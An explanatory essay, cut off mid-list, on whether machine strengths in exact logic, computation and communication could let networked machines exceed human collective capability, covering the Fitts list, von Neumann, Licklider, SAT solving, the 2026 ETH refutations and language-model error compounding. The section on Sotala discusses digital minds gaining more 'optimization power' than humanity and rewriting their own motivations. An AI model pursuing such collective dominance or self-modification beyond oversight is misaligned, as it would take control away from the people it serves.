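# Machine advantages in logic, computation and communication, and whether networked machines could exceed human collective capability

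## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Psychologists, mathematicians and engineers have compared the strengths of computers and people since the early days of electronic computing. According to one old version of this comparison, computers outperform people mainly in exact logic, heavy computation and the speed at which they exchange information. A further argument is that if single machines have these advantages, a great many machines working together might achieve more than people achieve together.

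Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Machines outperform people in exact logic, that is, in deriving what follows with certainty from given premises.
2. Machines outperform people in heavy computation, which takes large numbers of elementary operations done quickly and without slips.
3. Machines exchange information faster than people do.
4. These are the main areas in which machines lead.
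5. Therefore a large enough machine collective could exceed human collective capability.

A machine collective here means many computers or AI systems that exchange information while working on a common task. Human collective capability means what people achieve together, whether as a team, a large organisation or humanity as a whole. Outperforming a team of five is a much weaker result than outperforming humanity.

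Steps 1 to 3 are measurements, or become so once someone fixes a task and a way to score it. Step 4 generalises over everything that people and machines do, so no single test can establish it, and whether it is true can change from one decade to the next. Step 5 is an inference from the other four, but it also requires that logic, computation or communication is what limits what groups can do, that extra machines keep adding output, and that the work does not stall on the things machines do badly. Human organisations also own computers, so a fair comparison is between machines working alone and people who have machines.

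Step 4 weakens the case for step 5. If machines lead in only three areas, a machine collective may fail wherever a project depends on something else. The conclusion would be easier to reach if machines led in many more areas, but step 4 would then be false.

### Basic terms

"Faster" in step 3 covers bandwidth, information rate and latency. The first two are measured in bits per second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as a coin toss. A character from an 88-character typewriter carries at most log₂ 88, or about 6.5, bits. Bandwidth is the number of raw bits a channel can carry per second. The information rate is usually lower because it excludes noise and whatever the receiver could have predicted. In English, for example, a "u" after a "q" adds almost no information. Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival.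 A lorry full of hard disks has very high bandwidth but a long delay, while a telegraph line has low bandwidth but a short delay.

"Machine" is ambiguous as well. In the older sources, it means a computer that executes a program somebody wrote. Much of the present discussion concerns language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and that users can prompt to answer questions, reason and use tools. A model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it takes actions, sees the results and continues. The computer running the model does exact arithmetic, but the text the model produces is not necessarily exact. Steps 1 to 3 could hold for computers and partly fail for agents. The argument works only if the machines in the conclusion have the strengths of the machines in the premises, or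 can use those machines as tools.

### The Fitts list

Steps 1 and 2 appear together in an American report on air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited an 84-page study for the National Research Council, written with nine colleagues, which asked among other things how to divide the work between human operators and equipment. It contained eleven statements about who did what better, which engineers still cite as the Fitts list. The human-factors researchers de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint all eleven. In shortened wording they are:

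| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
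| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Deductive reasoning goes from premises to what must follow from them, while inductive reasoning goes from observed cases to a general rule that may turn out wrong. Fitts and his colleagues included "computational ability" in their entry on deduction, so they treated steps 1 and 2 as a single advantage. They wrote that automatic computers were "superior in speed and accuracy to human brains in deductive reasoning", and that nobody had yet built a machine that reasoned inductively. Their list has no entry for step 3, machines passing information to each other. The entry on responding quickly to a control signal is about the reaction time of one machine.

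Something like step 4 comes from the human column, which was the less reliable half of the list from the start. The report warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". By 1962 Fitts called the list-making effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had also noticed a difficulty in principle. Anyone who understands how a person performs a function has a model of it, and should then be able to build a machine that performs it as well or better. On that view, the human column lists the functions that psychologists don't yet understand, and it should shrink as they learn more.

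The list of things people do better than machines has shrunk. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple theory that captures the main regularity of automation, but in 2011 they granted that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning into computers, and that machines beat people at chess and, under some circumstances, at recognising faces. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the exercise altogether. They argued in 2002 that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses to list, because automating one part of a job changes the part left to the person, often in ways nobody planned. This objection is stronger against using the list to design cockpits than against steps 1 and 2, because a computer adds faster than a pilot however the two share the work. It also counts against treating step 4 as permanent, as does Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often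 find abstract reasoning easier than perception and movement.

### Von Neumann's arithmetic

The mathematician John von Neumann, for whom the standard computer design is named, compared computers and brains numerically in *The Computer and the Brain*. Yale invited him to give its Silliman Lectures in the spring of 1956, but he was too ill to deliver them. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, his unfinished manuscript appeared as the book in May 1958, after his death.

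Von Neumann treated the neuron as a switch, since a nerve pulse is either present or absent, and wrote that the nervous system "has a prima facie digital character". This let him compare neurons with vacuum tubes and early transistors. Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), a commentary on this book and a second posthumous one, collects his estimates. The brain had about 10 billion neurons and a machine about 10,000 components. A machine component was 5,000 times faster than a neuron, acting in a thousandth of a millisecond rather than about 5 milliseconds, but the neuron used about 100,000 times less energy. Neural circuits were accurate only to about 1%.

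Von Neumann judged the brain to be ahead once size and energy use were counted, even though these figures seem to support step 2. In the book, he estimated that artificial components were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, and that neurons were 100 million to a billion times better in compactness and energy use. Dividing the second factor by the first, he calculated that the brain could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions per second for a given volume or power supply, because it had so many slow parts working in parallel.

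He immediately qualified the result by noting that parallel and serial work are not freely interchangeable, because some operations need the results of earlier ones. In a long chain of such operations, errors add up and later steps amplify the early ones. That is why a computer of the time might carry ten or twelve decimal digits. He estimated that the nervous system managed only two or three, and inferred that the brain must work with chains of much less "logical depth", meaning fewer steps in series. This gives a reason for steps 1 and 2 to go together, since a formal proof and a long calculation are both deep chains in which every step has to be right. Computers can sustain such chains, but the brain's own machinery apparently cannot.

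The estimate can be used to argue both for and against step 5. It is an early example of a large collective of slow elements outperforming a small set of fast ones, which is roughly how a defender of human organisations might describe them. But the brain's advantage depended on machines having only some 10,000 components.

### Licklider's narrow-band people

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, discussed communication in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He wrote that "men are noisy, narrow-band devices", though with nervous systems that have many channels active at once. In communication engineering, a narrow-band device carries few bits per second and a noisy one garbles some of them. Licklider did not present the idea as new, and introduced it with "As has been said in various ways". He described computers as very fast and very accurate but confined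 to one or a few elementary operations at a time. Von Neumann had drawn the same contrast between parallel brains and serial machines. This contrast contradicts the last machine entry in the Fitts list, which was the ability to do many things at once.

Licklider also contrasted the languages of people and computers. People naturally speak redundant languages built from 20 to 60 elementary symbols, while computers use nonredundant languages, usually with just two. A choice among 20 to 60 symbols carries at most 4.3 to 5.9 bits, so a human symbol can carry more information than a binary digit, but redundancy reduces this amount and people produce symbols slowly. Licklider gave no rates for either people or computers, and he admitted that his descriptions needed many qualifiers. For step 3, the paper provides a plausible description of people and computers, but the measurements came from others.

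He did collect some data on a related question, how much intellectual work is really computation. In the spring and summer of 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. He once spent several hours calculating to make six experiments comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. One person's record of his own work proves little, and he hoped he was not typical. Still, step 5 requires something like this to be true. If calculation and clerical work fill most of a researcher's day, machines that excel at them can speed research up a great deal, but only up to a point, because the remaining 15% takes as long as before.

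Licklider concluded that people and machines should work as partners. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, and machines would do the routine work in between. He expected a network of "thinking centers" joined by wide-band lines within 10 or 15 years, but he meant it to serve human users and spread the cost of the equipment among them. He was content with "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", after an interim that might last 10 years or 500.

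The premises about machine advantages are older than the conclusion that networked machines could exceed human collective capability. Fitts and his colleagues used them to divide up work in a control tower, von Neumann used them to explain why brains and computers must be organised differently, and Licklider used them to argue for joining the two.

### Sotala's four categories

The step to collectives is explicit in a survey written half a century later. Kaj Sotala was then at the University of Helsinki and a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, asked what might put a digital mind ahead of people. By a digital mind he meant any mind that runs on a computer, whether an artificial general intelligence or an "upload", a hypothetical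 human mind transferred into software. He sorted the advantages into four categories:

- Hardware advantages are greater serial speed, greater parallel power and more memory. Even a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking time a year.
- Self-improvement advantages come from a mind rewriting its own algorithms, adding specialised modules or changing its motivations. On one production-planning benchmark, performance rose 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, and better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 43,000 of that, against 1,000 for hardware.
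- Co-operative advantages are copying, co-operation without conflicts of interest, better communication and the transfer of skills.
- Human handicaps are the biases and computational limits that a digital mind might avoid.

Only part of this matches steps 1 to 3. Computation falls under hardware and communication falls under co-operation, but exact logic has no heading of its own. Most of the rest lies outside the three classic areas, so anyone who accepts the whole survey should doubt step 4.

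Step 5 depends mainly on the co-operative category. Sotala expected digital minds to communicate better for two reasons. They could communicate by "transmitting a vastly larger amount of information at once", and copies of one mind would misunderstand one another less because they would start with nearly the same concepts, whereas people attach somewhat different concepts to the same words. Skills might also pass directly from mind to mind, an idea close to Geoffrey Hinton's later argument about neural networks that share weights. Copies with a common goal could also avoid free riding, in which each member of a large group leaves the effort to the others because its own share makes no visible difference. A commentary on the survey from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) expressed doubt that this would be so straightforward, because self-interest might be useful to an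 intelligent machine and co-operation is imperfect even in ant colonies.

Sotala also addressed the objection that people already combine into something more powerful than an individual. James Bach had argued in 2010 that corporations, governments, churches and universities are intelligent agents more powerful than individuals, and that AI would add to their power without changing its kind. Sotala answered that organisations gain parallel power but no serial speed when they add people, that they lose efficiency as they grow, and that smaller interest groups inside them can capture their goals. These are real weaknesses, but he did not quantify them, and the limit on serial speed also applies to adding processors to a machine. He cited Amdahl's law, under which n processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If f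 is 90%, a thousand processors give a speedup of just under ten. A bigger group can instead take on a bigger problem in more detail, which is often what people want from it.

Sotala was concerned that digital minds could, as a group, come to have more "optimization power" than humanity, meaning a greater ability to achieve goals with the help of whatever allies and resources they control. This is step 5 with humanity as the standard of comparison, which some definitions of superintelligence also use. He did not claim to have proved it, and he wrote that how far anyone could realise the advantages was "an open question", since copying depends on having enough hardware and most of the other advantages depend on minds being easy to modify. The IEET commentary called the advantages "not quite enough in themselves" to establish the larger conclusions people draw from them, such as runaway self-improvement,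 because they must also be advantages of the right kind. Likewise, the four categories are not enough by themselves to establish step 5.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

"Machines are better at logic" can mean that machines have what economists call an absolute advantage in logic, or that they have a comparative advantage. A party has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better, faster or more cheaply than someone else. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work to do the task than someone else would.

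Suppose a machine can do 1,000 proofs or 10 experiments in a day, and a person can do 1 proof or 1 experiment. The machine has the absolute advantage in both. But doing one experiment means forgoing 100 proofs for the machine and only 1 for the person. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in experiments.

For example, suppose a laboratory needs 5 experiments a day and as many proofs as it can get. Working alone, the machine spends half the day on the experiments and produces 500 proofs in the other half. If a person who can do only one proof a day takes over one experiment, the machine runs the other four and produces 600 proofs, 100 more than it would alone.

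The claim in steps 1 to 5 is usually about absolute advantage. The Fitts list is a table of absolute advantages, and the rule that de Winter and Dodou extract from it, to automate a function if the machine surpasses the human, is based only on these. Step 5 is also about absolute advantage, since it compares how much each collective can achieve. Comparative advantage is relevant to a different question, whether people would still have useful work if machines were better at everything. Even if they would, that isn't evidence against step 5.

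The economic argument for dividing the labour also assumes that machine capacity is scarce. The person's experiment was worth 100 proofs only because the laboratory had one machine with limited time. If a second machine rents for $100 a day, each experiment it runs costs $10, and the laboratory has no reason to pay a person more than that. If the rent is $1 a day, the most the laboratory would pay is 10 cents. The person keeps the comparative advantage throughout, but its value falls with the rent and would be zero if machine time were free and unlimited.

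In 1960, Licklider could safely assume that computers would be scarce. He thought any large computer "too fast and too costly for real-time cooperative thinking with one man", so he wanted many users to share it. Sotala, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, considered what would happen if digital workers were abundant. If anyone can copy a digital worker, owners will keep making copies as long as each one earns more than its hardware costs to run, and competition will push wages for that kind of work down to about that cost. A person's wage for the same work then depends on the price of hardware, the only thing still scarce.

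## How far ahead are computers in calculation and exact logic?

Since von Neumann compared neurons with vacuum tubes and early transistors, the basic step of a machine has become thousands of times shorter, while neurons have stayed as they were. In round figures, the comparison is now:

| | Brain or person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one element | A neuron in the cortex fires about once a second on average, and a few hundred times a second at most | A processor core runs at 3 to 5 billion clock cycles a second |
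| Precision | 2 or 3 decimal digits in nerve signals, by von Neumann's estimate | About 16 decimal digits in standard 64-bit arithmetic, and more with suitable software |
| Working memory | About four unrelated items | Hundreds of billions of bytes in one server |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one Nvidia H100, a chip for running neural networks |

Using von Neumann's figure of 5 milliseconds for a neuron, computers have gone from 5,000 times as fast as neurons to about 20 million times as fast. A nerve pulse and a clock cycle represent different amounts of work, because a neuron may combine thousands of incoming signals before it fires. But both determine how many steps can follow one another in a given time. In half a second, a chain of neurons has time for about 100 steps and a processor core for about 2 billion.

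A machine's advantage in precision depends on the task. Even 16-digit arithmetic involves rounding, so programs for exact logic use whole numbers and symbols. AI chips often use lower precision to run faster. A popular 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, about the precision von Neumann guessed for the nervous system.

### What a brain computes and what a person can calculate

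Estimates of the brain's total computation vary by several orders of magnitude. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need in order to perform tasks as well as a brain. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored to a fixed number of digits. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The first counts signals between neurons, and the second scales up from a part of the brain, such as the retina, that engineers can already imitate. The third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation, and the fourth starts from the amount of communication inside the brain.

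The first method shows why the range is so wide. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. If each handles 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations, depending on how much of the chemistry matters to what the brain achieves. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷, so three moderate uncertainties combine to produce a ten-thousandfold difference.

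According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the work, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. An H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 and has since surpassed, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision when fully used. One H100 would therefore match the middle estimate, and a hundred would match the highest. Von Neumann's verdict on energy also depends on the estimate. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the brain performs about 35 times as many operations per watt as the chip, and at 10¹⁷ about 3,500 times as many, but at 10¹³ the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain. These estimates all assume the right software, so a chip that matches the brain in FLOP/s may still fall far short of it in ability.

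A person can direct very little of this capacity at arithmetic. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes 100 single-digit products and about as many additions. At two seconds per product and one per addition, that is about five minutes. If all 8 billion people did this at once, they would complete about 27 million multiplications a second, while one processor core can complete billions. A single core is therefore faster at calculation than everyone on Earth working by hand, whichever estimate of the brain's internal computation is right.

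The roboticist Hans Moravec argued on Edge that enormous searches can sometimes substitute for deeper human thinking. One of his examples was the Logic Theorist, a program that in 1956 found proofs about as well as a novice logician. Another was Deep Blue, which defeated the top human chess player in 1997 by combining a vast search with libraries of openings and endgames.

### How a SAT solver works

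SAT solvers are among the most heavily used search programs in exact logic. A SAT solver decides whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and at least one entry in each clause must hold. Many practical problems can be written in this form, including checking the design of a computer chip.

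Most modern solvers repeat five steps:

1. Guess a value for one variable.
2. Propagate the consequences. If all but one of the entries in a clause are false, the last one has to be true.
3. Continue until every variable has a value or a conflict appears, meaning a clause whose entries are all false.
4. After a conflict, trace which settings caused it and add a new clause that forbids that combination. This is called learning a clause.
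5. Backtrack to the point where the new clause forces a value, and carry on from there.

If every variable has a value and there is no conflict, the formula is satisfiable. If a conflict appears when no guesses are left to undo, no assignment can satisfy the formula.

A formula with four variables and eight clauses shows the procedure. It comes from Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, who used it to illustrate a format for writing proofs:

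1. a or b or not c
2. not a or not b or c
3. b or c or not d
4. not b or not c or d
5. a or c or d
6. not a or not c or not d
7. not a or b or d
8. a or not b or not d

The solver first guesses that a is true. This forces nothing yet, so it guesses that b is also true. Clause 2 now requires c, and clause 4 then requires d. But clause 6 forbids a, c and d from all being true, so there is a conflict. Since c and d both followed from a and b, the solver learns "not a or not b".

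The solver then undoes its guess about b but keeps its guess about a. The learned clause makes b false, clause 7 makes d true and clause 3 makes c true. Clause 6 fails again. This time everything followed from a alone, so the solver learns "not a".

With a false, the solver tries setting b to true. Clause 8 makes d false, clause 5 makes c true, and clause 4 fails, so b must be false. Clause 1 then makes c false, clause 5 makes d true, and clause 3 fails. No guesses remain, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

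Three guesses and four conflicts have eliminated all 16 assignments. The saving is small here, but learned clauses apply throughout a search. In a formula with 1,000 variables, the single clause "not a or not b" would eliminate a quarter of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

Heule, Kullmann and Marek used this technique on an open problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question was whether it is possible to divide all the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither group contains a complete triple.

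They proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided in this way but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. To express the problem as a formula, they gave each number a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple adds two clauses, one that forbids putting all three numbers in the first group and one that forbids putting them all in the second. After simplification, the formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

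They solved it by a method called cube-and-conquer. A "cube" is a set of values for some of the variables, which defines one case. A first program, which tests the effect of possible choices before making them, split the problem into a million cases, then split each of those again, giving billions of smaller ones. A second solver solved these using clause learning. The work took about two days on 800 processor cores, a total of about 35,000 core-hours, or four years on a single core.

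Anyone can verify a valid division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. But to show that no valid division exists for 7,825, the solver had to rule out every possibility, and its proof came to almost 200 terabytes. The proof was still 14 terabytes after compression, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte record of the cases, from which others can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 core-hours.

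A separate program checked the proof in about 16,000 core-hours. It verified the initial simplifications, the refutation of each of the million cases, and the claim that together the cases covered every possibility. The translation of the original question into a formula needed its own check, but the translating program has only 19 lines, so a person can read it.

Route planning has the same gap between finding an answer and proving that no better one exists. In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, proving that no shorter trip existed took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of computation on one machine.

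### Which problems divide well among machines

The triples problem suited a large number of processors. Its million cases were independent, so no core had to wait for another's result. Each case consisted of 12 to 49 fixed values, which took almost no time to send to a core. There were 1,250 cases for every core, which evened out the differences between easy and hard ones. Heule and colleagues reported a speed-up almost proportional to the number of processors.

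Little of the work was serial. The first split took about 1,000 seconds on one core and the rest took about 126 million core-seconds, so Amdahl's law alone would allow a speed-up of more than 100,000. How fast the machines could exchange information hardly mattered, except for storing the proofs. This is a clear success for a machine collective in logic, but step 3 of the argument explains almost none of it.

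Solving cases independently can waste effort, because a clause learned in one might have shortened the work on another. Heule and colleagues avoided some of this waste by giving all the subdivisions of a case to one solver, which kept its learned clauses from one to the next. Splitting every branch to a depth of 20 yes-or-no choices produces about a million cases, but on hard problems of this kind some branches are much harder than others. Heule and colleagues therefore stopped splitting a branch when a measure of its remaining difficulty reached a set level.

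People also contributed a great deal. Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would take 300,000 core-hours with the splitting program's standard settings. They cut this to 35,000 by adjusting the settings by hand. Without that adjustment, they would have needed nearly 7,000 cores instead of 800 to finish in the same two days.

Other logic problems are hard to split among processors. In a deduction with great logical depth, each step depends on the one before, so extra processors don't speed it up. Propagation within a single case is often like this. Machines keep their advantage in such work, but adding more machines doesn't increase it.

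### The growth of cases

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. For 100 variables this is about 10³⁰. A machine that tested 10¹⁵ assignments a second would need about 40 million years to try them all. A million such machines would need 40 years, but adding 20 variables to the formula would bring the time back to 40 million years. Making a collective a million times larger therefore lets it search only 20 more variables in the same time.

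That calculation applies to trying every assignment blindly. A solver could refute the triples formula, despite its thousands of variables, because the clauses ruled out most combinations early. For the hardest formulas, the important question is how quickly the work must grow under the best possible method. Researchers usually study this with 3-SAT, the version in which each clause has at most three entries. Before October 2026, the running time of the best known algorithms grew roughly as 1.307ⁿ. With 100 variables, this is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, far below 10³⁰, but each added variable still increases the steps by about 31%.

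In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that some growth of this type is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assume it.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is probably false. It is the conjecture that, for some fixed c > 0, any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that would refute it, and both used AI heavily to write the proofs. The exponent in the new running time is n multiplied by log log n/√(log n), up to a constant. That factor shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work.

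The algorithms exploit the fact that a formula is much easier to solve when it splits into independent parts. If 100 variables fall into two sets of 50 with no clause connecting them, a program can search each set separately, checking 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas are too interconnected for this. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains how one of OpenAI's methods gets around the problem. The method creates a family of altered formulas, some of which do split, so that the number of solutions varies along a smooth curve across the family. The solution counts for the formulas that split determine the curve, which then gives the number of solutions to the original formula.

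For example, the clauses "x or y" and "y or z" share the variable y, and five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Dias and Lima gradually replace y with z in the second clause as a parameter T goes from 0 to 1. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause involves only z, so the two clauses are independent and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. That value and the slope of −2 are enough to recover the original 5.

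The evidence for the refutations is strong, though expert review was unfinished in the latest accounts. Alkan (2026) reported in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* that by 7 November volunteers had rechecked both companies' proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Outside researchers had also used Lean to close a gap between the companies' models of a computer and the standard one. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, were organising a public examination but had not given a verdict. On 19 November, the University of California San Diego described the examination but did not certify the proofs either, according to Eurasia Review's summary.

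In October, Lance Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but already considered it safe to assume that ETH was "toast" (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Other researchers had meanwhile produced further arguments against ETH, and on 28 November *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one.

The practical effect is negligible so far. Dias and Lima assumed OpenAI's proof is correct and calculated how large a formula must be before the guarantee is better than trying every assignment. If the unstated constant in the exponent is 3, the general guarantee helps only beyond about 10¹²⁶ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, they extracted the actual constants and found that the guarantee helps only when the number of variables and clauses takes more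 than a billion binary digits to write down. Williams, who had doubted ETH for years, called the work "still a theoretical result" in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, though he thought it could lead to much more efficient methods.

Weaker assumptions about hardness remain plausible. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent in the running time from L, the length of the formula, to a smaller fixed power such as L^0.99. The new algorithms don't do that, and the paper shows that many results based on ETH still hold under SH with slightly weaker bounds.

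Nobody has proved this hypothesis, or even that 3-SAT has no efficient algorithm, which is the P versus NP question. One published article claimed to show that SAT needs almost exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that its argument "falls far short of a proof" because it made an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms. The growth of cases therefore severely limits every known method, but it may not limit every possible one.

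### Questions no program can settle

Other limits are proven. A SAT problem has finitely many assignments, so a computer can in principle always solve it. But a computer can't always settle statements that refer to all whole numbers or to the behaviour of any program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop.

To prove this, suppose a program H could always determine whether a program will eventually stop. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D in either case, so H can't exist. Alonzo Church and Turing used related arguments to show that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic with "for all" and "there exists", whether the statement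 has a proof.

A machine can list possible proofs one by one and will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, it may search forever, and no general method can determine in every case whether a proof exists. Connecting more machines doesn't remove this limit, known as undecidability, because one computer with enough time and memory can simulate the whole network. Nobody has demonstrated a person reliably deciding questions that no program can, although some philosophers have argued that human mathematicians escape the limit.

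### Proofs too long to read

Computer-assisted proofs can be too long for most mathematicians to check by hand. This problem came to public attention in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. Thomas Hales had the same problem with his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid of oranges. The referees could not certify all the calculations, so Hales led a project that completed a formal, machine-checked proof in 2014. The four-colour theorem has had a formal proof of this kind since 2005.

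In both cases, mathematicians devised the main argument and machines handled the cases. Heule and colleagues point out that the triples proof is different because the solver generated nearly all of it, and that from a human point of view it is "a giant heap of random information". They found only a partial explanation for the result. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are together in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are together in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so that number can't go in either group. But the finding that those four numbers are always placed that way came from the search. Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists.

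A short checking program can verify a formal proof of any size, so length does not make such a proof unreliable. This includes the 17 million lines of Lean behind a 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, described in Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*. But the checker cannot determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In early November, the ETH reviewers still had to settle that by comparing the formal definitions with the textbook ones.

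## Do language models share the computer's strength in logic?

A language model runs on hardware that calculates very reliably, but its output can still be wrong. To extend a text, the hardware does billions of multiplications and additions with the model's weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is "17 × 24 =" and the calculation makes "418" the most probable continuation. The correct answer is 408, even though the chip may have carried out every multiplication as designed. Similarly, a spreadsheet can calculate reliably and still give a wrong answer because someone entered the wrong formula.

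Programmers write the rules of a SAT solver and can prove that each one is sound. A language model instead gets its procedure from training, which adjusts the weights until the output resembles the training text or earns a reward. The resulting procedure may work on familiar cases but fail on unusual ones. Modern AI models run on the same kind of chip as the program that checks proofs in Lean, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the models as "fuzzy and statistical" and the checker as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless".

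### How errors compound

If each step of an argument is right with probability p, and the errors are independent and uncorrected, then n steps in a row are all right with probability pⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If errors become ten times rarer, a chain can be ten times as long with the same overall reliability. Von Neumann thought the nervous system had a similar weakness and inferred that it must rely on short chains. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the formula in talks from 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers.

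His argument depends on the two assumptions behind the formula, and both often fail. Suppose a model misreads one problem in a hundred and gets every step of that problem wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Its reliability per step is 99%, but it solves 99% of 100-step problems instead of the 37% given by the formula, because its errors are concentrated in the problems it misreads.

A program can reduce errors by requesting each step three times and keeping the majority answer. An error rate of 1% per step then falls to about 0.03%, and a 100-step task succeeds 97% of the time. This calculation holds only if the three attempts fail independently. If the model has learned a wrong rule, all three may contain the same mistake. When several agents work together, errors can also spread from one to another.

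### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested language models on long chains of steps. It compared reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate working before they answer, with standard models from the same developers. The models were given four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and taking people across a river in a small boat.

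On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to zero. Shojaee and colleagues also put the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, but the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. They concluded that reasoning models have fundamental limitations.

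Compounding errors explain some of this collapse. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish 10 disks in 36% of attempts, 12 disks in about 2% and 15 disks practically never. Accuracy can fall to zero as a few disks are added, without a sudden change in the model's ability. But compounding doesn't explain why one model could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, and fail a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the training text contained few examples of the larger river crossings.

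*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised three objections:

- The models could write only a limited number of tokens, so the longest solutions didn't fit. The scoring program counted an answer that stopped early as a failure of reasoning.
- Some of the river crossings had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the models got no marks for these cases.
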